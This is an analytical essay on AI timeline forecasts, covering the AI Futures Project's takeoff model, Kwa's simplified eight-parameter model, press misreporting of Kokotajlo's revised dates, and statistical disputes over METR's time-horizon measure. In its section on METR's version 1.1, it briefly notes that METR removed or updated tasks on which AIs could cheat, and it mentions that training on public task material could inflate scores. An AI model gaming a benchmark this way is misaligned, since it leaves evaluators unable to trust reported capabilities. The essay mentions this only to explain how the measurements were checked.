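The first stage, in which AI takes over coding, ends with the Automated Coder (AC), the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. In the simulation, an AC is an AI that, using 5% of the company's computing power, could do as much coding alone as the engineers could without any AI. It can be slower and more expensive than the superhuman coder, so it should arrive a little sooner.

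In the second stage, AI takes over the judgement that researchers use to choose a direction, pick experiments and learn from the results, which AI Futures Project calls research taste. The stage ends when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the model, the speed of software research is research taste multiplied by the rate at which the company completes experiments. That rate depends on coding labour and computing power, and neither can replace much of the other. Once AI writes all the code, extra coding labour helps less and less, because computing power still limits the experiments.

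The third stage is the feedback that follows, as AI researchers build better AI researchers. AI Futures Project asks whether improvements in taste could keep this accelerating with no extra computing power. Suppose each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste, and β measures how much harder software is to improve as it gets better. Each doubling of research speed then takes b times as long as the last, where

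b = 2^(β/m − 1)

If m is larger than β, b is below 1 and the doublings get faster. Lifland's median values, 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, give b = 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The AI 2027 model used a b of about 0.7. The doublings get faster in 38% of the new simulations. Many of the others still reach superintelligence within a few years, because computing power keeps growing.

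### How a time horizon becomes a date

The old model extended METR's time horizon trend against the calendar. The new one extends it against effective compute. Brendan Halstead, who helped to build it, explained the procedure in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*:

1. The forecaster chooses the 80% time horizon that an AC would need. Lifland chose 125 years and Kokotajlo chose three.
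2. The program estimates the effective compute available at each past date, which turns METR's record of horizons by release date into a record of horizons by effective compute.
3. It extends that curve to the chosen horizon and reads off the effective compute an AC needs.
4. A separate S-shaped curve gives the share of coding tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. The modellers make it reach 100% at the AC's level and match their estimate of how much AI helps coders today.
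5. As the share rises, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster. The AC arrives when effective compute reaches the level found in step 3.

Halstead said that the model uses the time horizon only to set this level, and that biological anchors could set it instead. The structure is therefore close to Cotra's, which also compares a requirement with a growing supply, but the requirement now comes from a benchmark rather than the brain.

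In a model based on effective compute, the horizon grows more slowly if companies expand their computing power more slowly. One commenter doubted that this was an improvement for the next few years, because Moore's law fits a straight line against time slightly better than against cumulative investment. Another cited a comparison of 62 technologies in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. Investment and production have usually grown steadily, so it is hard to tell from past data which approach is better. Their forecasts for AI will differ if growth in computing power slows around 2030, as many forecasters expect.

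The horizon requirement was more disputed. Kwa thought that both 125 years and three years were "complete overkill" for the point at which coding stops holding up research. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years, which was a large part of why his own figure was lower. Another commenter defended the high number as an allowance for tacit knowledge, the things people learn on a job and never write down. Kwa also asked whether a three-year horizon meant an AI that could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or one that could do the job with less feedback. A forecaster choosing between three years and 125 has to decide which of these abilities the number describes.

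### Where the extra years came from

AI Futures Project compared the two models with every parameter set to Lifland's median. The old time-horizon method gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model gave December 2031. The group divided the five-year gap between the January 2027 and December 2031 dates roughly as follows.

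| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | about 2 years |
| Computing power for experiments now limits progress | about 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year |

Only part of the last row is clearly new evidence. The 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland's old parameters implied, which accounts for 0.6 years, or 12% of the shift. That figure may be too high, since the group looked only at 80% horizons and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had done well at 50%. But the slower projections for computing power and staff may also partly reflect news from 2025, which the group did not separate out. If the last two rows were all evidence, the share would be 40%, so at least three of the five years came from changes to how the model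 works.

The first row includes the group's two largest earlier corrections to the old model, for diminishing returns and the speedup bug. It also includes the replacement of an optimistic choice about how the speedup grows, which mattered about as much as the bug. The December post starts its comparison from the uncorrected April 2025 version. The group's corrections had already moved that version's median by 27 months, so nearly half of the five-year shift does not depend on the new design.

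### What the forecasters added

Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for the AC, and his all-things-considered median was mid-2032. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2085. His own median was later than the simulations' mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for the possibility that companies run short of training data. He thought the similar allowance he made in April looked right in hindsight, but he made the new one smaller because his group had tested the new model better. That is a sensible way to learn from an error, though one past case gives little guidance on how large the next error will be.

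Kokotajlo kept his simulation's median and widened the distribution on both sides. He felt intuitively that the AC was no more than five years away, but he thought this intuition was probably wrong and mostly relied on the calculation. He said he would move his dates earlier if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and later if it only doubled. He expected the recent speedup in time horizons to fade within a year or two, because companies had sharply increased their use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and could not keep expanding it at that pace. Publishing these expectations in advance made it harder for him to explain away results that contradicted them.

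### Eight parameters instead of 33

Kwa visited the AI Futures Project's office to understand its model and wrote a summary of the equations, but still found the model very complex. In February 2026, after about 15 hours of work, he published a reduced version in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The reduced version drops the time horizon and research taste, and cuts the parameters from 33 to eight. It forecasts when 99% of the tasks in AI research and development will be automated.

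One equation describes how fast software improves:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is its rate of improvement. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so as f rises, more people are available for each one. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power contribute, and a higher β means that each improvement makes the next one harder.

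The other equation describes how the share of automated tasks grows:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

Here σ is an S-shaped (logistic) curve between 0 and 1, C × S is effective compute, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation increases as AI improves. The two equations form a feedback loop in which better software automates more tasks and that automation speeds up software improvement.

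| Input | Kwa's value or range |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Growth in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of that sum | 12% to 35% |
| Improvement in software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
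| Computing power | grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

Kwa described these as educated guesses based on other timeline models and on asking around. He made three assumptions that he considered conservative. The first is that progress never becomes superexponential on its own. The second is that the share of research that AI automates approaches 100% but never reaches it. The third is that extra work on automated tasks cannot make up for the tasks that people still have to do, so if AI does 90% of the tasks, research labour is at most ten times as productive.

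Kwa gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another, and says he doesn't put much weight on the exact date. By 2035, most of the simulations have AI software at least a thousand times as efficient as today's.

At the middle value of each range, going from 37.5% automation to 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Software improves fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate held, the milestone would arrive in September 2031. The full model gives a date about a year later, because computing power grows more slowly after 2029 and software gets harder to improve.

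The feedback from automation speeds up research only modestly. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation makes human labour go about 62 times further, but α is only about 0.21 with middle values, so research goes 62^0.21, or about 2.4, times as fast. Most of the rest of its growth comes from computing power. Readers who distrust predictions of runaway self-improvement can therefore reject most of this feedback and still get a date in the 2030s.

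### One parameter worth two decades

Kwa dropped the time horizon because he thought the larger model was too sensitive to it. That model's "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effort than the last. According to METR, changing this one parameter can move the forecast date for the AC from 2028 to 2049.

The toy forecast's formula shows why. The table gives the number of months to each forecaster's threshold, starting from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes. It is based on a working year of 2,000 hours and a first doubling time of 5.5 months, which was Lifland's median estimate at the time.

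| Horizon an AC needs | Each doubling 20% shorter | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (Kokotajlo) | 26 | 42 | 76 |
| 125 years (Lifland) | 27 | 48 | 105 |

The two thresholds are a month apart if doublings shorten quickly and more than two years apart if they don't shorten at all. In the AI Futures Model, the gap without shortening is even wider because the last doublings fall in years when computing power is growing slowly. Kokotajlo found that switching to steady doublings moved his AC date from 2029 to 2034. Another member of the group used a website whose default settings were then Lifland's, made each doubling only 1% easier than the last, and got January 2040.

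A deeper problem, raised by a commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, is that the main arguments for superexponential growth concern how an AI's measured horizon relates to its ability. They are not reasons to expect the ability itself any sooner. If the forecaster has fixed the required horizon at 125 years, a steeper curve reaches it sooner, so the forecast AC date moves earlier even though nobody has learned anything about the pace of AI progress.

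One of the modellers replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace coders, so it makes sense to define the requirement in terms of horizon length. This works if a forecaster has good reason to believe in a specific threshold. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's thresholds differed by a factor of about 40, which suggests that neither had a strong reason for choosing theirs. A forecaster who changes their view of the curve's shape should probably reconsider the threshold too.

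Kwa proposed estimating uplift directly, arguing that even rough estimates of it give much narrower ranges than the time horizon does. They do in his model, but he guessed those ranges too. A wide range of dates may accurately reflect how little anyone knows about the link between test scores and real research, and leaving that link out of a model doesn't remove the uncertainty. A better argument for his approach is that companies can measure uplift now, whereas nobody can test an AI on a 125-year task.

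### Superhuman researchers before 2036

Kwa experimented with several versions of the model and concluded that "any reasonable timelines model" will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

This has some support as a claim about median dates. AI Futures Project reports that GATE, a model by Epoch AI that includes the wider economy, gives AGI in 2034 with median parameters, and that Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. But it is too strong as a claim about what will happen, even by the standards of Kwa's own model. He found that the date moves past 2036 if automation is so slow that going from 50% to 73% takes more than a 37-fold gain. He concluded that a late date would need both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. But his range for that gain goes up to 67-fold, so slow automation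 alone can move the date past 2036. If the distribution peaks in the middle of its range, about one draw in ten is above 37-fold.

The milestone is also different. Kwa's model never reaches full automation and has no separate measure of research taste, whereas a superhuman AI researcher has to match the best human researchers in taste. Kwa regards early research taste as continuous with the planning involved in coding, which may be right but is an extra assumption.

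The exception for hitting a wall also needs a clearer definition. Kwa describes a wall as growth in computing power and labour slowing around 2030, no breakthroughs in AI design, and no new way for companies to spend resources on better performance. His main forecast already includes the slowdown in computing power and labour growth. If people count any disappointing decade as a wall, no outcome could contradict the claim. It would be easier to test if he said how slow software progress would have to become to count as a wall, for instance less than doubling in a year.

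Some well-informed people expect later dates without predicting a halt. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Full automation is a harder milestone than automating AI research, so Erdil and Kwa could both be right. Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, which shows how wide a distribution with a late median can be.

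### Detail against simplicity

Kwa suggested that a complex model is more prone to overfitting, matching the quirks of past data so closely that it predicts new data badly. This is a risk for the parts of the AI Futures Model that use METR's trend. But the group set most of the 33 parameters by intuition, and Kwa's complaint in the comments that so many parameters force readers to trust whoever estimated them applies better to these. For example, the model's formula for research taste implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median human researcher would have ideas about 50 times as good. Kwa had no idea whether this was valid, and no human researcher is anywhere near that level.

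Removing a parameter from a model can hide an assumption instead of eliminating it. Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties in timelines, but his model fixes that progress at fivefold a year. Using Epoch AI's older estimate of threefold delays the milestone by about 17 months in the steady-growth calculation above. Kwa also assumes that automated tasks never hold up the rest, which makes research faster than it would be if AI were slow or expensive to run.

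The detailed model is better for finding out why people disagree, because someone who thinks that experiments will be short of computing power can change that setting and see the new date. Kwa's simpler model is more useful for finding out which disagreements matter. In his sensitivity analysis, the date changes a lot with diminishing returns and the speed of automation, but hardly at all with the other inputs.

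Neither model can be checked much against the past. Kwa thought a backcast probably wasn't feasible, because his model is mainly about the effects of automation and there was very little automation before 2025. But his model does make predictions that people can check. By the steady-growth calculation, the average uplift in AI research should rise from 1.6 at the start of 2026 to about 2.5 a year later with middle values, 4.3 with fast automation and 2.1 with slow automation. A good measurement in early 2027 could confirm or rule out the fast case, but it would be hard to tell 2.5 from 2.1, even though those two cases put 99% automation almost three years apart.

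Kwa took the similar dates as a sign that the larger model's conclusions are "fairly robust to simplifications". They show that an early-2030s date doesn't require superexponential growth in time horizons, the assumption that titotal and others had criticized most. They are much weaker evidence that the date is right, because both models share an equation for software progress and an S-shaped curve for automation. Kwa also chose his computing projection for the years after 2030 to resemble the AI Futures Project's, so if that projection is too high, both dates are too early.

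A more independent check would use different data. AI Futures Project tried one by extrapolating the revenue of leading AI companies, which was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The calculation doesn't use time horizons or effective compute. But Lifland pointed out that fast-growing companies usually slow down as they get bigger, so a forecaster has to explain why AI companies wouldn't, and the explanation is likely to rest on the same beliefs about AI's abilities.

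### How the revision reached the newspapers

Journalists began reporting on the new model in the first week of January 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of The Guardian's story, reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now set 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay of about three years and gave the same 2034 horizon.

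The 2027 in these stories was a mode. The Irish Examiner called it a "most likely" guess and mentioned that some of the team had longer timelines, but then compared it with a different kind of number. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues had tried to prevent such comparisons in November 2025 with a note in the foreword of *AI 2027* (2025), explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

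The 2034 date for superintelligence came from the model's website, which at the time opened with Lifland's parameters, but reporters presented it as Kokotajlo's view. It was also the result of a single run with every parameter at its median. Lifland's full set of simulations gave a median of about mid-2036 for an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. A reader who compared the single run's date with that median would conclude that superintelligence comes two years before the weaker AI it builds on.

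By October, the errors had combined into one claim. Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The history AI Futures Project published in January is quite different.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
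| The change that Voss attributed to Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, but he moved it to 2028 before AI 2027 came out. The reported change was almost three times as large as the actual one.

AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. It conceded that its old medians and new modes had been hard to find, and said that other readers had also struggled to follow how its views had changed. It maintained that the website had clearly labelled the parameters as Lifland's, but changed the default to Kokotajlo's anyway. A table at the top of the December post showing each forecaster's old and new medians would probably have prevented most of the confusion.

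The stories also gave readers the wrong idea of why the forecast had changed. Voss cited slower real-world progress and limits to scaling, and The Guardian's report quoted outside experts on how uneven AI's abilities are and how slowly society changes. The group had attributed only 0.6 of the five years to slower progress than it expected. Kokotajlo had encouraged the misunderstanding by posting in November, before the model came out, that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". The Independent presented that post as an explanation of the new model. The forecast was also out of date when Voss's article appeared. Six months earlier, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

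## Disputes over the time-horizon measure, 2025 to 2026

Both AI Futures Project models extrapolate METR's time horizons, so an error in the horizons becomes an error in the forecast. Statisticians and bloggers reanalysed METR's data in 2026, and METR revised its own figures twice. The estimated long-run trend barely changed, but the horizons of individual AIs and the claim that progress had sped up both proved very uncertain.

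### From task results to a time horizon

METR gives an AI several attempts at each task, usually six to eight, and scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If nobody has completed it, a researcher estimates the length. METR then fits a logistic curve to the AI's results, as Alexander Barry explains in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The formula amounts to

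success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The values of h and β are those that best fit the AI's passes and fails, with less weight given to each task in a large family of similar ones. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. Its success rate on this curve is 82% for tasks that take a person one hour and 40% for tasks that take 24 hours. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so few results constrain the long-task end of the curve.

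METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

METR uses release dates only in the last step, when it plots the logarithm of each AI's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

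### What changed in version 1.1

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or AIs could cheat on them. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved the tests to Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute, which made little difference to the results.

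Some of the AIs' horizons changed even though the AIs themselves had not. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Lower horizons for old AIs and higher ones for new AIs made the recent trend steeper. The last two columns of the table show how long it would take to get from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to one working month.

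| Period used for the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Months to one working month, old tasks | Months, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 32 | 32 |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 27 | 21 |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 18 | 14 |

The trend over the full period barely changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for AIs from before 2023. For the later periods, changing the tasks made the forecast four to six months earlier, without any new information about AI. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different range of difficulty, and considered them an improvement.

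In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The program had included a penalty that made every curve a little too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%.

### The limits METR acknowledges

In a January note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), Kwa warned that people overstate how precise the horizons are. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was then 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

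Horizons also differ between kinds of work. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to use a computer by looking at the screen. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance jobs, a job's price does not predict whether an AI will succeed, although price should roughly track the hours of work. Kwa didn't know why. Such results weaken the case for treating human time as a general measure of difficulty.

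METR also cannot measure very high reliability, because estimating a 99% time horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole suite contains.

Kwa still stood by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the extrapolation to a one-month horizon at 50% success around 2030. He argued that such a trend can hold despite large errors in individual horizons because the horizons span several orders of magnitude, so it doesn't matter much whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

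### Fourteen tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, a blog post by shash42 (2025), pointed out that leading AIs had horizons between one and four hours during 2025, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it had failed every task between two and four hours. There were only about six of these longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. Since the topics of the tasks were public, a company could also raise its AI's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

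shash42 suspected that the logistic curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically, because an AI's overall score, without any information about which tasks it had passed, was enough to reproduce the trend. A METR employee replied by fitting a deliberately crude alternative curve, which also gave an exponential. The employee's explanation was that the tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and that AIs' scores on them rise at a steady rate. Another commenter added that the doubling time depends on when each new AI solves more tasks, which no choice of curve can determine. shash42 accepted that the logistic curve probably didn't matter. The complaint about the number of tasks stood, and one of the original study's authors agreed that it belonged near the top of any list of limitations.

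In his note, Barry tried about a dozen ways of fitting the success rates of Opus 4.6, the AI most sensitive to the choice of method because it was closest to the end of the task suite. Reasonable methods lowered its 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised its 80% horizon by up to 100%. Much of the difference came from very easy tasks. If an AI unexpectedly fails a few of them, its fitted curve becomes shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

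Barry also tested the effect of leaving out public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. This usually changed a model's 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few research-engineering tasks accounted for nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 does well on that type of task generally, so Barry suspected that the result mainly showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

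### Whose hours?

In *Against the METR graph*, a January 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin focused his criticism on METR's measurements of how long people took to complete the tasks. METR had about three successful timings per task, from people it found mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, and offered a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. On problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired. Witkin also noted that METR's error bars don't account for uncertainty in the human times.

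These are good objections, and METR accepts several of them. It says on its methods page that the times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project, and it compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers. Other choices shorten the times. For example, METR ignores failed attempts, and counting them as evidence that the work takes longer would raise the estimates for some tasks.

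Witkin's other complaints are weaker. He thought AIs might have seen up to two thirds of the tasks in METR's main set, or their solutions, in training, but Barry's check on private tasks found little effect for most AIs. He also argued that METR's headline result should have been that no AI passed 30% of the messier half of the tasks. That result describes the AIs of early 2025, and Kwa and colleagues had found that AIs were improving at a similar rate on messy tasks as on the less messy ones.

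Barry estimated how noisy the human times are. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to be overestimates, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its error was upwards. To estimate the effect on the horizons, he added more noise to the data, found that they rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested lowering Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%. With the public tasks also removed, the horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes using METR's usual curve. He warned readers not to take these figures too seriously, because adding the same amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

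An alternative measure was even more sensitive to the human data. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares an AI's success rate with people's and finds the task length at which the two are equal. By that standard, Claude had roughly caught up with the people METR timed. But if properly motivated people would do twice as well on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes. The date for reaching human level would move much less, from early to late 2026.

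### An S-curve with a low ceiling

The most direct challenge to the exponential trend came from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated 9 February. They fitted METR's time horizons for 15 leading AIs, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an S-curve, which accelerates at first and then levels off. Their curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date. The mean squared error was 27.37 for their curve and 339.93 for METR's exponential.

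The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because both numbers measure how well the curves fit in minutes, and only one curve was fitted that way. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, the fit depends almost entirely on the newest AIs. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon by 10% adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, while missing GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of ten adds less than 0.1. On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold miss counts for almost 600 times as much as the 10% one.

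The S-curve has to double roughly every 80 days in its early section to pass near the 2025 horizons. Extending it back to February 2019 gives GPT-2 a horizon of well under a thousandth of a second, but this miss adds almost nothing to the curve's error when the error is measured in minutes.

Both errors are also in-sample, so they measure how well each curve fits the points used to choose it. The S-curve has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two, which gives the S-curve an advantage on this measure regardless of how well it predicts results for new AIs. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and present their curve as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

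Even so, the curve implies a ceiling that can be tested against the horizons of later AIs. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. The horizons on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3, released in April, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The implied ceiling is therefore around 200 minutes, or a little under three and a half hours.

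| AI | Date METR added it | 50% horizon | Compared with a 200-minute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 289 minutes, old tasks | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | 719 minutes, version 1.1, corrected | 3.6 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 May 2026 | in the range where METR warns of unreliable results | at least about 5 times |

Opus 4.5 had passed the ceiling seven weeks before the date on the paper. That result alone was weak evidence against the curve, because its interval started at 110 minutes. Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with the curve. Version 1.1 raised some horizons, but even a 55% increase, like GPT-5's, would raise the ceiling to only 310 minutes. Barry's adjustments for noise and public tasks bring Opus 4.6 down to about that level, so reconciling it with the curve requires accepting all of those adjustments and the most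 generous ceiling. When METR added Mythos, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that does better. It multiplies an S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning, the step-by-step working that companies began training AIs to do in 2024. In the model, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to do so in June 2026. A product of S-curves can look exponential for years if a new curve starts rising whenever an old one levels off. In a simplified version that they analyse mathematically, growth slows steadily as each technology matures, so it stays exponential only if there are new breakthroughs. The forecast therefore depends on how often breakthroughs come, which can't be determined from METR's data.

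This model roughly matches METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. If METR's long-run trend continued from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon, the horizon would reach about six and a half hours by that month. Opus 4.6 had already scored nearly twice that on the newer tasks in February. A plateau might still come at a higher level, but METR's tasks are now too short to detect one.

METR doesn't fit S-curves because it is hard to estimate the ceiling from early data points, a problem Lifland and Jurkovic also had with RE-Bench. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested that possibility more fairly by fitting four kinds of growth, including an S-curve, with the same statistical method. All four predicted the task results about equally well, as titotal's six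 curves had all fitted METR's earlier data. The S-curve almost never reached a one-month horizon at 50% success, while the other three reached it at mean dates of November 2027, January 2028 and September 2028.

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower an AI's average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects this, since they fit it to all the tasks of each length. Moss then withdrew the statement that METR had calculated the horizon for a task of typical difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The two models probably differ partly because Moss's treats errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Forecasters who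 start from an 80% horizon, as Lifland and Kokotajlo do, should therefore allow for a much wider range than METR's error bars suggest. In Moss's steady-growth case, the choice of definition moves the date of a one-month horizon by 20 months.

### The flat stretch

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, asked in October 2026 whether longer tasks are always harder for AIs. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a spline, a flexible curve that can rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others, and used the same spline for all the AIs.

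They also built a version based on item-response theory, which exam boards use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. Each task has a hidden difficulty that depends on its length, its family and something particular to the task. This version also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, an AI would get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. Running one task eight times therefore gives much less information than running eight different tasks.

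They compared the methods using the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. They divided the task families into five groups, fitted each method to four groups and scored its predictions on the fifth. The baseline was a version of METR's curve in which every AI has the same slope, because Barry had found that it predicted unseen tasks best. Both new methods beat the baseline on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest AIs the methods gave nearly the same answer.

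The spline is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. An AI that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more improvement. METR's graph shows both steps as the same tenfold rise.

Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not challenge the exponential growth, and they found unexpected support for METR's numbers. Their method estimates each AI's general ability on the tasks without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons do. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of ability on its tasks even where the values in minutes are wrong.

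### Is a doubling always the same size?

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) doubted that either time horizons or test scores measure how much better one AI is than another. An AI's horizon doubles with each rise of about six percentage points in its score on METR's tasks. The same results therefore look like steady progress on a graph of scores and explosive growth on a graph of horizons.

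Lewis thinks time horizons have grown so quickly because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them, a pattern that research on human test-taking supports. He also argues that taking horizons literally leads to absurd conclusions. For example, the corrected horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which would make that one step a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

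A METR researcher had answered an early version of this argument in the comments on shash42's post. If an AI's horizon doubles, its user steps in half as often, but each problem takes longer to fix because the AI has written more code and failed in a more complicated way. The researcher guessed that on tasks much longer than the horizon, a doubling might make people only about 1.2 times faster. This estimate is consistent with Lewis's view that doubling an AI's horizon doesn't double its usefulness.

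Relabelling the axis does not change the date when a given curve crosses a forecaster's threshold, because the threshold moves with the curve. But the choice of axis does affect extrapolation. A straight line through the scores must stop at 100%, while one through the logarithms of the horizons can continue indefinitely. A forecaster who extends either line needs a reason to expect progress to continue in a straight line on that scale, and the past fit is only weak support.

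### Did the trend speed up?

*METR Time Horizons*, a post responding to version 1.1, estimated recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its author, like Kokotajlo, expected the boost from reinforcement learning to fade within a year or two, but saw the current pace as a sign that AGI might be about three years away.

The flat stretch weakens some versions of this claim. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025. If the horizons are taken literally, a trend starting with GPT-4 includes an almost tenfold rise that required little improvement.

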